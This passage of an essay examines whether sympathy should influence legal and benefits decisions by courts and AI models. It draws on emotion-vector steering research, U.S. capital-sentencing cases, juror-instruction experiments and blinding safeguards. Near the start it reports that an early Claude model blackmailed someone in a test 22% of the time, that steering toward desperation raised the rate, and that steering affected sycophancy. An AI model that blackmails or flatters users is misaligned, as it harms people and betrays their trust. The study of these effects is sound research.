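Experiments like Anthropic's can test causes more directly, by changing a model's internal activity and observing what it does. In the full paper, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 words for emotions. For each one, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, and recorded the model's internal activity as it read them. They then calculated a characteristic pattern, called an emotion vector:

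emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

After removing patterns that also appeared in neutral text, the researchers could add a vector to the model's activity, a method known as steering:

steered activity = ordinary activity + strength × emotion vector

Steering changed what the model preferred to do. Without steering, an early version blackmailed someone in a test 22% of the time. Steering toward desperation raised that rate, and steering toward calm lowered it. The researchers also report effects on sycophancy, which is closer to leniency than blackmail is.

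In one of their prompts, which resembles a hardship story, the user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. This prompt activated the "loving" vector, as did the other emotional situations they tried. In a separate set of prompts, the same vector became more active just before the model's reply, whatever emotion the user had expressed. The model therefore seems to prepare a caring response to the person it is talking to. But these users wanted advice or a reaction, and the model did not have to decide whether they qualified for anything.

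A person's sadness can persist after a story ends, but the vectors in this study mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the words the model was reading or about to write. The emotional activity may therefore fade when a model turns from a sad letter to a credit score. It does not always disappear, though. After a user mentioned a difficult period in their marriage, the model's activity still differed as it read an otherwise identical description of an anniversary party. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects to calling these patterns emotions because they alter a model's output without reorganising its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals.

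It is also uncertain what the vectors represent. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot distinguish an emotion from the kind of situation that usually produces it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that much simpler word statistics can match a story to the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. This weakens the evidence that the model has an abstract concept of each emotion, but it does not explain the effects of steering. A vector that seems to represent compassion might instead represent a person in need, and suppressing it could make a model worse at recognising hardship that the rules require it to consider.

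Steering is also uneven across models, and finding a pattern linked to empathy does not guarantee control over its effects. In *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, Cadile (2025) looked for a pattern linked to sacrificing efficiency on a task to meet someone's needs. The pattern was almost perfectly detectable in three small models, but steering succeeded only 65.3% of the time in Qwen 2.5. In another model, strengthening the pattern worked 94.4% of the time, but reversing it produced empty answers and fragments of code.

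The study closest to judging, *Sparks of Rationality*, steered a small Qwen3 model toward particular emotions as it assessed invented legal cases. Anger made the model choose harsher punishments, as it does in people. But in decisions about public assistance, anger made the model more generous, as sadness did, while angry people tend to give less. The researchers suggest that the pattern they used to induce anger may have mixed personal anger with moral outrage.

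*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) also studied punishment, but by prompting models rather than examining their internal activity. It compared 4,068 participants simulated by language models with 1,159 adults who could pay to punish someone for unfairness. Asking the models to report their emotions made them punish more. The cost of punishing affected the models' decisions less than people's.

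None of these experiments altered a model's representation of compassion while it decided on a plea for leniency. The appeal from the student with the unfinished assignment would be a good test case, because Llama-3-8B approved it far more often when it included the hardship story. If weakening a compassion vector removed that difference in approval rates without changing how the model responded to relevant evidence, that would be good evidence that something like sympathy had caused the difference.

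## When should sympathy count?

Making a model less responsive to compassion would improve its decisions only where the rule gives compassion no weight. Compassion may count in one decision in a case but not in another. In the forged-visa case from *Heart Versus Head*, for example, the father's motive was irrelevant to the forgery ruling but could properly affect his sentence. Maroney treats the forgery issue as a relatively pure question of law, which judges should settle by analogy and by the usual methods of reading statutes. The forgery ruling should therefore be the same whether the defendant is the father or a man working for a cartel.

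Facts that arouse sympathy can sometimes matter to guilt as well as punishment, because some offences and defences depend on why a person acted. Even at sentencing, where courts consider much more about a person's life, American judges have disagreed about which kinds of sympathy a jury may act on.

### "Mere sympathy" in a capital trial

In *California v. Brown* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far a state may tell jurors to set sympathy aside when deciding whether to impose the death penalty. The jury had convicted Albert Brown of raping and murdering a 15-year-old girl. At sentencing, his lawyers presented 13 witnesses. Relatives described him as peaceful, a psychiatrist attributed the killing to shame and fear over sexual dysfunction, and Brown asked for mercy. The judge told the jurors not to be swayed by "mere sentiment, conjecture, sympathy, passion, prejudice" or public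 opinion, and they sentenced Brown to death.

California's highest court overturned the sentence, because a capital defendant has a constitutional right to have the jury consider sympathetic facts about his character and history. The US Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. The majority did not dispute that right, but thought a reasonable juror would take "mere sympathy" to mean sympathy with no basis in the evidence, because otherwise three days of testimony would have been pointless. The majority also thought that emotion unrelated to the evidence was much more likely to turn a jury against a capital defendant than in his favour.

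Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, wrote that hardship matters at this stage because someone whose crime stems from a deprived background or a mental problem may be less to blame for it. The sentence should therefore be a "reasoned moral response" to the person and the crime. On this view, jurors treat the hardship as a reason and give their pity no separate weight. In *Saffle v. Parks* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated her phrase and found that its earlier cases did not stop states from requiring such a response instead of one based on jurors' whims.

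Justice William Brennan, who dissented in Brown's case, doubted that jurors would understand the instruction this way. California's lawyers had argued that it excluded only "untethered" sympathy, meaning sympathy unrelated to the crime or the defendant. Brennan pointed out that this distinction did not appear in the instruction. He argued that if the word "mere" allowed tethered sympathy, it would also allow tethered prejudice, which nobody would accept.

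Brennan also had evidence from trials. Brown's prosecutor had told the jury that the relatives' testimony was irrelevant to its decision and that the judge would instruct it not to be swayed by sympathy. In another case, a prosecutor had dismissed the defendant's service in Vietnam as a "sympathy ploy". O'Connor shared Brennan's concern and wanted the California court to check whether the instructions and the prosecutor's speech had together misled the jury. Brennan had better evidence of how people used the instruction in practice than the majority, which relied on what it thought a reasonable juror would understand.

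### A family's grief

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) concerned sympathy for the victims. A jury had convicted Pervis Payne of murdering a woman and her two-year-old daughter and of attacking her three-year-old son, Nicholas, who survived. At sentencing, Nicholas's grandmother testified that he cried for his mother and sister. The prosecutor told the jurors that Nicholas would one day want to know what kind of justice had been done. Tennessee's highest court called the grandmother's testimony "technically irrelevant" but upheld the death sentence.

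Four years earlier, in *Booth v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court had barred such testimony from capital sentencing, reasoning that a family's grief usually reveals nothing about how blameworthy the killer is. In *Payne*, six of the nine justices overruled that decision, reasoning that punishment has always depended on harm as well as blame. A bank robber who shoots and kills a guard can face execution, but one whose gun misfires cannot, although he is equally to blame. A state may therefore treat a family's loss as relevant, unless the evidence is so inflammatory that it makes the trial unfair.

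Justice John Paul Stevens objected that a killer can't foresee exactly how a family will suffer, so those details add nothing to his guilt. He also argued that juries could not apply such evidence consistently, because nobody decides in advance how much grief should turn a life sentence into death. He thought the bank robber's case was different because the robber can foresee a death and the legislature has already fixed the consequence. The majority considered it unfair to let Payne's family praise him while the victims' family stayed silent. Stevens replied that the victim was not on trial, and that criminal procedure deliberately protects defendants from a much more powerful state.

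After *Payne*, states may let a capital jury hear about the grief of a victim's family, but they must let it consider the defendant's own history. When a model advises on a sentence, whether a sad story should count depends on whose story it is, which decision it bears on and what the law currently allows, rather than on how sad it is.

### The case for dispassion

Equal treatment is the clearest reason to ignore sympathy where it has no legal role. If two men paste the same visa into the same kind of passport and a judge convicts only the one who worked for a cartel, the judge has in effect punished him for that work.

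Deciding by sympathy also favours people who are good at arousing it. Two claimants may have the same illness, but the one with a lawyer or better English can describe it more movingly. Suttle and Lillis accept that a fair decision-maker must be open to persuasion, because natural justice gives people the right to be heard and to argue for the result they want. But the outcome should depend on the merits of their case, not their advocate's skill.

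People also need to be able to predict how the law will apply to them. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new nation with an AI judge that is far more predictable than any current legal system. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the wording of a law, cannot call this a dystopia, because predictability is their only guiding aim. Anyone who still objects must, in Kieffaber's view, be relying on morality. Many textualists would reply that they also want elected legislatures rather than judges to make the law. Predictability is not enough in any case, since a judge who always ruled for landlords would be perfectly predictable.

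Some lawyers fear that admitting any emotion would undermine the rest of the legal system. Henderson (1988), in *The Dialogue of Heart and Head*, reports law dean Mark Yudof's view that empathy in legal decisions would risk bias and prejudice and could even mean the end of law.

### What emotion might add

In a lecture published as *Reason, Passion, and "The Progress of the Law"* (1988), Brennan argued that judges can approach objectivity only if they recognise how their feelings and experiences influence their reasoning. He called sensitivity to those feelings something "more to be nurtured than feared". Henderson similarly argues that emotion is more dangerous when judges deny it, because a judge who claims to have no feelings about a case has no reason to examine them. Maroney adds that expecting judges to be dispassionate makes their work harder and encourages them to try to suppress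 their emotions, often without success.

A supporter of dispassion could accept all of this, because it is an argument for self-examination, not for ruling in favour of the person one pities. If the argument is right, judges who examine their reactions should treat likeable and unlikeable parties more equally, but none of the experiments on judges described earlier tested this. Self-examination may also be of limited use to a model, because its written reasoning can omit whatever influenced its decision.

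Emotion may also help people notice what matters. An official who feels concern when a claimant mentions a hospital may ask for the date of admission, which may decide the claim. Henderson argues that without such responses, law can become a rigid habit that criticism does not change, whereas anger at an injustice can prompt people to correct it. But the same official may feel less concern for a curt claimant with the same illness, and so may not ask. Asking about illness on every late-claim form would reveal the fact in both cases.

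Mercy is harder to replace with a better form. In Brown's case, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote separately that a decision to spare someone may come from sympathy, and that society deeply values this capacity. A juror might think the defendant is fully to blame but still feel compassion and want to let him live. Blackmun wanted to protect that juror's ability to show mercy, but O'Connor's "reasoned moral response" leaves little room for it.

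But juries would show such mercy unevenly, much as Stevens feared they would respond unevenly to grief. Uneven mercy may still be better than none when the alternative is death. This argument for mercy is weaker for university places or research grants, where leniency towards one applicant can mean rejecting another.

### A better judge or a more formalist one?

The remaining argument for emotion is that it can alert judges when a rule is producing a bad result. Posner and Saran have this in mind when they ask whether GPT-4o, which followed precedent and ignored the generals' characters, was a better or worse judge than the humans. They think the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on old disagreements about what judging is. A formalist would say the model did better, while a realist would say the judges' willingness to depart from a rule may be a strength. They lean towards the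 realist view, and in their summary of the paper they doubt that there are many cases in which strict rule-following is desirable and emotion merely gets in the way.

The war-crimes appeal only weakly supports that view. If requiring "specific direction" lets guilty commanders go free, it does so whether or not they are sorry. The American judges may have had good reasons to depart from precedent, but a general's regret was not one of them. If they were correcting a bad rule, they should have treated both generals alike, but they were more lenient to the regretful one.

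Judges can also object to a rule and still apply it. In Norton and Rapoport's conversation about the experiment, Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says she would "hold [her] nose" and follow binding law even if it created a bad precedent. She might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider its approach. She also has a limited power to "do equity", which lets her respond to hardship within the law.

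Posner has another reason for wanting human judges that does not depend on their being more accurate. In a lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, he said that when a case could go either way, he wanted a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

### A late claim from a hospital patient

Suppose a benefits agency gives people 14 days after losing a job to claim support. A woman applies on day 20 and explains that she was in hospital, too ill to apply, from day 2 to day 18.

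If the rule has no exceptions, the agency must refuse her. Her illness explains the delay but does not change the date, so a model that ignores it reaches the correct decision. The result is harsh, and the agency may have good reason to change the rule. But that reason applies to every claimant who was too ill to apply on time, including those who attract little sympathy.

Now suppose the agency must accept a late claim if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Her time in hospital is then evidence of whether she had good cause. A model that dismisses it as an irrelevant appeal to sympathy makes a legal error, much like the one Brown's prosecutor urged on the jury.

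The table shows how three imaginary models would decide 100 such claims under each rule if every claimant could prove they had been too ill to apply.

| Model | Approved with no exceptions | Approved with "good cause" exception | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all hardship | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Approves everyone with a sad story | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Applies the rule | 0 | 100 | 200 |

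A test using only the strict rule could not distinguish the first model from the third, because both would refuse everyone and have a decision drift of zero. But under the second rule, the first model would wrongly refuse all 100 claimants. Low sensitivity to hardship is therefore not enough to show good judgement. Chun and Elkins's models did worst on positive controls that depended on whether documentation was adequate, and a good-cause rule requires similar judgements.

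Under the good-cause rule, the dates and severity of the woman's illness should affect the decision, but her skill in describing a frightening night on the ward is still irrelevant. The agency should treat her the same as a claimant with the same medical record who writes only "I was in hospital". A good test would therefore vary the facts of the illness and the emotional force of the account separately.

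The agency may also need proof before it decides. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to create unemployment benefit cases, some of which lacked a fact needed for a decision. Four leading AI systems had access to the relevant law and official guidance, but on average they handled only 15% of the incomplete cases correctly. They usually approved or refused the claim when they should have asked for more information. More advanced prompts improved this, but also made the systems withhold decisions in clear cases. If the woman had sent no medical records, the right response might be to request a discharge letter, and a test that allowed only "approve" or "refuse" would exclude that response.

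In *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both excessive rigidity and unsupported leniency or harshness, using 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed alternatives, one that applied the statute regardless of the circumstances and one that argued from the story without proper legal support. The researchers tested models on 128 of the cases and recorded which of the three judgments each model's outcome most resembled.

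Four commercial models disagreed with the court's outcome 53 times, and 39 of those answers were closer to the rigid judgment. GPT-5.6 disagreed eight times, seven of them on the rigid side. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, disagreed 185 times, and 125 of those answers were closer to the unsupported judgment. These unsupported judgments did not necessarily involve pity. The study treats the court's outcome as correct, so if sympathy had improperly swayed the court, a model that resisted it would be counted as wrong.

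## How do courts try to keep sympathy out, and does it work?

A court that decides a hardship story should not count can try to keep it from influencing the verdict in several ways. The judge can withhold the story from jurors, save it for a later hearing, restrict what lawyers say about it, or tell jurors to ignore it. An appeal court can also overturn the result. Psychologists have tested instructions to jurors far more often than the other safeguards. Most of their experiments use evidence that makes a defendant look guilty, so their results apply only indirectly to sympathy.

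### Keeping evidence from the jury

American federal courts exclude irrelevant evidence. Evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The daughter's illness in the forged-visa case does not make forgery more or less probable, so a judge could keep it from a jury.

Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence that may mislead jurors or inflame their feelings, but only if dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion "substantially" outweigh its value as proof (quoted in Hougham, 2011, *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*). Because the dangers must substantially outweigh the value, the rule favours admission. In the bankruptcy experiment, for example, the debtor's visit to a sick mother had some bearing on whether the debtor had acted in good faith. A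 judge who thought the visit's value as proof and its emotional pull were about equal would let a jury hear about it.

Excluding evidence requires no self-control from jurors, but its effect depends on how they would have used that evidence. Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, tested this with 1,432 Americans recruited online, who heard an ambiguous case about $5,200 stolen from an employer's safe. The defendant was found guilty by 56% of those who heard only the proper evidence and 94% of those who also heard about an illegally recorded phone call in which he admitted the theft (percentages calculated from the published odds). Five other groups heard about earlier crimes or suspicions instead of the recording. Their conviction rates ranged from 47% to 61%, not detectably different from the rate in the group that heard only the proper evidence.

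American law treats both kinds of evidence as dangerous, but here only excluding the recording would have protected the defendant. Similarly, some hardship stories may need excluding much more than others. Courts also can't use rules of evidence to exclude some appeals to pity, such as a defendant's crutches or a wife's tears.

### Closing arguments and warnings against sympathy

In closing arguments, lawyers can turn admissible facts into a plea for mercy. When the question is guilt or liability, American courts generally forbid them to ask for a verdict based on sympathy, or to ask jurors to imagine themselves in a party's position. The opposing lawyer usually has to object to enforce these limits, and objecting may make matters worse.

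Wilson, Spellman and York (2014), in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, noticed that in earlier experiments, jurors who heard the disputed testimony always heard an objection to it too. They added conditions that separated the two. Objections increased mock jurors' use of incriminating testimony, while random interruptions reduced it. The researchers conclude that jurors take an objection as a sign that the lawyer is worried about the testimony. They studied testimony, not speeches, but a lawyer who objects to an account of a dying child may also make it more influential.

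At the end of a trial, the judge may warn jurors against sympathy in general, as the judge in Albert Brown's case did. The closest tests are of other instructions, and they suggest that instructions have little effect. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* cites a meta-analysis of 150 results, in which the average correlation between receiving an instruction and jurors' behaviour was only 0.07. If about half of jurors would convict, that amounts to a difference of roughly seven percentage points in the conviction rate.

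The New Jersey study tested a detailed warning about the weaknesses of eyewitness evidence. Mock jurors who received it relied much less on weak identifications. But the warning made them more sceptical in general, without making them better at telling good identifications from bad ones. A warning against "mere sympathy" might similarly lead jurors to discount relevant hardship too, as Justice Brennan feared.

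### Telling jurors to disregard what they have heard

When a witness or lawyer reveals something the jury should not know, the judge can declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors. Because this is expensive, judges usually tell the jury to disregard the remark instead. Judge Learned Hand said this required a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, describe three reasons an instruction to ignore information might fail. Jurors may not want to obey, especially if they resent a restriction on how they decide. They may try to obey, but the effort may keep the information in mind. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. Finally, the information may already have changed how jurors understand the other evidence. A juror who learns that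 a defendant's child is ill may interpret the defendant's hesitant answers as worry instead of guilt, and may keep that impression even after putting the child out of mind.

The main summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. It combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and an instruction to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. If the judge allowed the evidence after an objection, the dispute made it more influential, which is consistent with Wilson and colleagues' findings.

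Steblay and colleagues call the influence that remained after an instruction small but "quite robust". Chun and Elkins put it at 0.30 to 0.45, which is somewhat larger than "small" usually means.

Jurors complied better with instructions to disregard evidence when the judge explained that it was unreliable, hearsay (a second-hand report) or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said only that it was obtained illegally. Doob, Finlay and colleagues (2007), in *Criminological Highlights*, quote the researchers' explanation that jurors resist giving up evidence they believe is probative. Reminding jurors at the end of the trial to disregard anything the judge had ruled out also seemed to help.

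These results offer some hope for dealing with sympathy. If a hardship story is irrelevant under the governing rule, a judge can truthfully tell jurors that it has no bearing on the case, which is one of the reasons that worked. But jurors may accept that a sick child proves nothing about the crime and still think the child's illness matters morally.

### Testing stronger measures

Engel and colleagues compared four ways of dealing with the illegal recording. In each, participants learned that the judge had agreed it should not have been admitted. The effect size in the last column compares each group with people who never heard about the recording.

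| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|
| No recording | 56% | – |
| Recording, with no instruction | 94% | 0.96 |
| Recording, with an instruction to disregard it | 82% | 0.58 |
| Recording, with an explanation that it violated the defendant's rights | 83% | 0.59 |
| Recording, with a bonus for deciding as most people did without it | 75% | 0.41 |
| Recording, with a warning that ignoring it is hard and a request to try | 75% | 0.39 |

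All four measures reduced convictions, but even the most effective one removed only about half the effect. Explaining the defendant's rights worked no better than the plain instruction, as expected from the meta-analysis when the reason given is based on illegality. No court could offer the bonus, which was only $0.50, but its effect shows that people could do somewhat better when they had a reason to try.

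The request to make an effort may also have led another group to overcorrect. Among people who had heard about an earlier conviction, it reduced guilty verdicts to 40%, below the 56% among people who had not heard about it. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but it illustrates a risk. Someone who tries to correct for a bias has to guess its size, and may correct for one that never existed.

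Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four measures in combination. In their case, the defendant claimed self-defence over a shooting in a bar fight, and the jury improperly heard about an old conviction. In one measure, the defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak. In another, the judge explained that old convictions are less relevant. In the other two, which came before the evidence, jurors promised to disregard anything inadmissible or gave advice to help future jurors do so.

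The first experiment assigned 322 people to the 16 possible combinations of the four measures. No measure had a significant effect alone. The only significant result was the interaction among all four (p = 0.03), which does not directly compare jurors who received every measure with jurors who received none. The researchers tested 15 effects, so if none of the measures worked, chance would still produce at least one result this strong more than a third of the time.

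A second experiment, with 624 new participants, made the direct comparison.

| What mock jurors heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 43.5% |
| Earlier conviction, without objection | 44.7% |
| Earlier conviction, with an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| Earlier conviction, with the instruction and all four measures | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.37). The full package did significantly better than the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone (p = 0.049). An ordinary two-tailed test gives p = 0.098.

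A more basic problem is that the old conviction raised guilty verdicts by only about one point when nobody objected to it, so the package had almost no bias to remove. Jurors who received the package also convicted less often than those who never heard about the old conviction. If that drop is real, the package may have made jurors more reluctant to convict in general instead of helping them disregard one fact. Sandberg and colleagues describe the results as early promise and call for more testing before any reform. A better test would use evidence known to change verdicts, such as Engel and colleagues' recording.

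### The case for imperfect instructions

The legal scholar David Sklansky thinks lawyers have become too cynical about jury instructions. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), he argues that the instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than others. Jurors can't forget on command, but the judge only asks them not to use what they heard. All legal reasoning relies on people being able to do this to some extent.

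Sklansky lists 33 published experiments with mock jurors, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and occasionally backfired. In one early study, jurors who were told to disregard a defendant's insurance awarded more damages. In another, from the London School of Economics, an instruction completely removed the effect of an earlier conviction in both a rape case and a theft case. Later authors often reported that study as a partial success or a failure.

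He also finds flaws in the research that would make instructions look worse than they are. Many experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. This shows whether the instruction removes the evidence's effect entirely, but not whether it reduces it. Some researchers treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Others used instructions that made little sense. In one bank robbery case, the instruction let jurors use an earlier conviction only to help identify the robber, which allowed the inference the law is trying to prevent.

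Sklansky suspects that journals and researchers have also favoured results that show instructions failing. His opponents sometimes misread him. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a Stetson University note for trial lawyers, quotes his opening remark that instructions "do not work" without mentioning that he later rejects it.

Sklansky and his opponents disagree partly about what counts as a successful instruction. Sklansky thinks the right test is whether an instruction's failures add noticeably to the ordinary imperfections of a trial. Engel and colleagues' plain instruction reduced guilty verdicts from 94% to 82%, so it helped, as he would expect, but without the recording the figure would have been 56%. By his test, the remaining gap of 26 points is a serious failure. The Supreme Court has accepted that some evidence, including certain confessions, is too powerful for an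 instruction to cure, and Sklansky's position allows for such exceptions.

### How far this evidence applies to pity

Jurors might find it easier to set aside pity than a recorded confession. Disregarding the confession may mean acquitting someone they believe committed the crime, but they can disregard an appeal about a sick child without making their verdict less accurate.

Sympathy may also be hard for jurors to ignore. Wilson and colleagues cite research showing that people find emotionally charged information especially hard to suppress. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, found that mock jurors in a theft trial could ignore evidence with neutral details but not evidence with unusual ones. A memorable hardship story is more like the unusual evidence.

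The experiment closest to a test of pity is probably *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981), in which 288 mock jurors watched a videotaped trial. They followed an instruction to disregard evidence for conviction but not an instruction to disregard evidence for acquittal. This suggests that instructions may be weakest against material that favours leniency. The wider research doesn't confirm this difference, since Steblay and colleagues found that evidence for either side kept some influence after jurors were told to disregard it. The result also may not apply to pleas for pity, which, unlike evidence for acquittal, may give jurors no reason to doubt the charge.

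### Separate hearings and deliberation

In American capital trials, jurors first decide whether the defendant is guilty, and only then hear about things like a sad childhood or an illness that might justify a lighter sentence. Without a separate sentencing hearing, the judge would have to tell jurors to ignore this evidence when deciding guilt but consider it when choosing the sentence.

The forged-visa experiment asked some of the judges both questions at once, but no version postponed the sentence, so it cannot show how much separation helps. Separation is less useful when the same fact bears on both questions. If a defendant killed a violent partner, the partner's violence may support both a self-defence claim and a lighter sentence, so the jury has to hear about it from the start. Feelings from the first hearing can also carry over to the second.

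Deliberation has helped jurors follow instructions in some experiments. In several mock trials, when a juror mentioned inadmissible evidence, others reminded that juror to set it aside. Sklansky describes an experiment in which an instruction seemed to work completely for jurors who deliberated but only partly for those who decided alone. The deliberating jurors changed their verdicts without changing their private beliefs. That is enough for a court, since a juror may remain convinced that the defendant deserves mercy as long as this belief does not decide the vote.

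*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Inadmissible Evidence* (Carretta and Moreland, 1983) reports more mixed results. Inadmissible wiretap evidence biased both people's views of the defendant and what they said in the group discussion, but the researchers still thought that deliberation could help jurors control the bias. Few experiments have tested whether it does, and only four of the tests in the meta-analysis measured verdicts after deliberation.

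Discussion among jurors can also introduce errors. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory and decision-making* tested a judge's warning about false information from other jurors. The warning did not affect mock jurors' memory errors or decisions, and a quarter of them did not remember receiving it.

### Written reasons and appeal

Judges who sit without a jury often have to explain their decisions in writing. This is meant to make them check their own reasoning and let a higher court check it too. But judges can write a sound legal argument for a conclusion they favored out of sympathy, as some of the judges in the war-crimes appeal may have done. An appeal court can use these explanations to correct a bad argument, but they seldom show why the judge found it convincing.

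Juries usually give no reasons, so an appeal court has to estimate how the improper material affected the jury. American courts let a verdict stand if the error was "harmless". Hougham distinguishes two versions of this test. In one, the court considers whether the error affected how this jury reached its verdict. In the other, it considers whether the remaining evidence would have been enough for a hypothetical jury to convict. The second is easier to apply, but a court using it can uphold a verdict that the actual jury reached for the wrong reason.

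Appeal courts rarely reverse verdicts because of errors about evidence. A survey of federal cases from 1990, cited by the 2005 study of judges, found 30 such reversals, at a time when federal courts held about 20,000 trials a year. In 16 of the 30, the trial judge had wrongly admitted evidence. These figures show that appeals correct few wrong verdicts, but not how many verdicts were wrong, because many losing parties never appeal and many errors are harmless.

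Appeal courts also presume that jurors follow instructions, which rules out much of the inquiry. Yet they sometimes assume that jurors won't. Sandberg and colleagues describe John Poole, who was sentenced to life in prison at 18 after his lawyer failed to object to an inadmissible statement. The court excused the lawyer because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn attention to it.

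In American criminal cases, higher courts also cannot review the verdict when jurors acquit a guilty person out of pity, because the prosecution cannot appeal a jury's acquittal.

### Judges who have already seen the evidence

Courts often apply the rules of evidence less strictly when a judge decides the case alone, on the theory that training and experience help judges ignore what they should not use. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested this theory in 2005 with seven scenarios. Inadmissible information influenced the judges in five of them, sometimes after they had excluded it.

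The judges had difficulty ignoring a demand made in settlement talks, a private conversation between a lawyer and client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal convictions, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. The convictions are the most relevant to sympathy, because they may have made judges like the plaintiff less.

In the other two scenarios, the judges set the information aside. One involved evidence that police had obtained by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer. In the other, judges had to decide whether police had sufficient grounds for a search while ignoring what the search had found. Wistrich and colleagues point out that both directly involved constitutional rights. Judges may take those rules more seriously or have more practice in applying them. These explanations apply less to a rule against being moved by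 a sad story, so the five scenarios in which judges failed to disregard information are probably a better guide to how they handle sympathy.

A judge can shield jurors from evidence by ruling on it while they are out of the room, but has to read it to make the ruling. If the same judge then decides the case, excluding the evidence means trying to ignore it. The 2005 study recommends that a judge who supervises settlement talks should not go on to decide the facts, and that courts should favour jury trials because jurors can be shielded from material that judges have to see. An easier but partial measure is to make the judge think about everyone the ruling will affect, as the class-action version of the strip-search case may have led judges to do.

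### Blinding the decision-maker

Forensic science has a similar problem, because an examiner who knows that a suspect has confessed may see a match in an ambiguous sample. *Confessions That Corrupt*, a study of people later cleared by DNA evidence, found that cases with false confessions were more likely to contain several errors in the evidence than cases with mistaken eyewitnesses. The most common additional error was invalid or improper forensic science, which is consistent with confessions influencing experts who are supposed to be assessing other evidence.

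Blinding keeps sympathy out by withholding the information that would prompt it. Police use blinding in identity parades, where the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect. Douglass and Steblay (2006), in *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, reviewed experiments in which witnesses heard remarks such as "Good, you identified the suspect". The remarks made witnesses remember being more certain of their choice and changed how well they thought they had seen the culprit. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is cannot make such a remark, even by accident.

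In a forensic laboratory, a case manager can read the whole file and give the examiner only the samples and facts the analysis requires. The examiner can also record a conclusion about the sample from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's, and receive further information in stages, so nobody has to ignore anything they know.

A court, or an institution using a model judge, could divide the forged-visa case in the same way. One judge would read the whole file and give a second judge only the passport, the visa and the wording of the law. The second judge would rule on forgery and learn about the daughter only at sentencing. The first judge might still feel sorry for the father, but would not decide whether he was guilty.

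The division costs more, and it moves the difficult judgement about relevance to the person who prepares the file. If a benefits deadline has no exceptions, that person can safely remove a hospital stay from a late claim. But if the rule excuses lateness for good cause, removing the stay would hide the fact that should decide the claim, and the deciding official could not notice the omission.

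## Which safeguards would work for models, and how can they be tested?

An institution that uses a model can divide a case between two judges much more cheaply than a court can. One copy of the model can read the whole file, while another decides the same case without seeing the plea. One person can't do both, because people can't forget a story on request, and a second person might disagree with the first for unrelated reasons. Two copies of a model have the same training and can receive the same instructions, so their decisions can differ only because of the missing text and ordinary randomness.

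Other court safeguards also have counterparts for models, but researchers have tested hardly any of them on pleas for pity. Most of the evidence concerns other irrelevant information, such as a person's race or the answer a user hopes to hear.

| In court | For a model | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | A fresh copy decides without the plea | At least one extra request | Tested for race, gender and the user's identity |
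| Instruction to disregard | A line in the prompt | Almost none | Tested, with unreliable results |
| Excluding evidence | A separate model removes the plea | Extra requests and checks | In real use for race, untested for hardship |
| Agreed statement of facts | A model extracts the facts before the decision | Writing the checklist or rules | Tested on eligibility, but not with pleas |
| Separate sentencing hearing | Separate requests for eligibility and discretion | One extra request | Untested |
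| Written reasons | Each reason cites a rule and a quoted fact | Longer answers and checks | Untested as protection against pity |
| A jury | Several models vote | One request per model | Tested, with small gains when errors are shared |
| Appeal | A person reviews disputed decisions | Staff time | Indirect |

### Deciding the case afresh

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested the fresh-copy approach, which it calls self-blinding, on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1. The test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Eight versions of each decision gave the person a different combination of race and gender, and a ninth mentioned neither.

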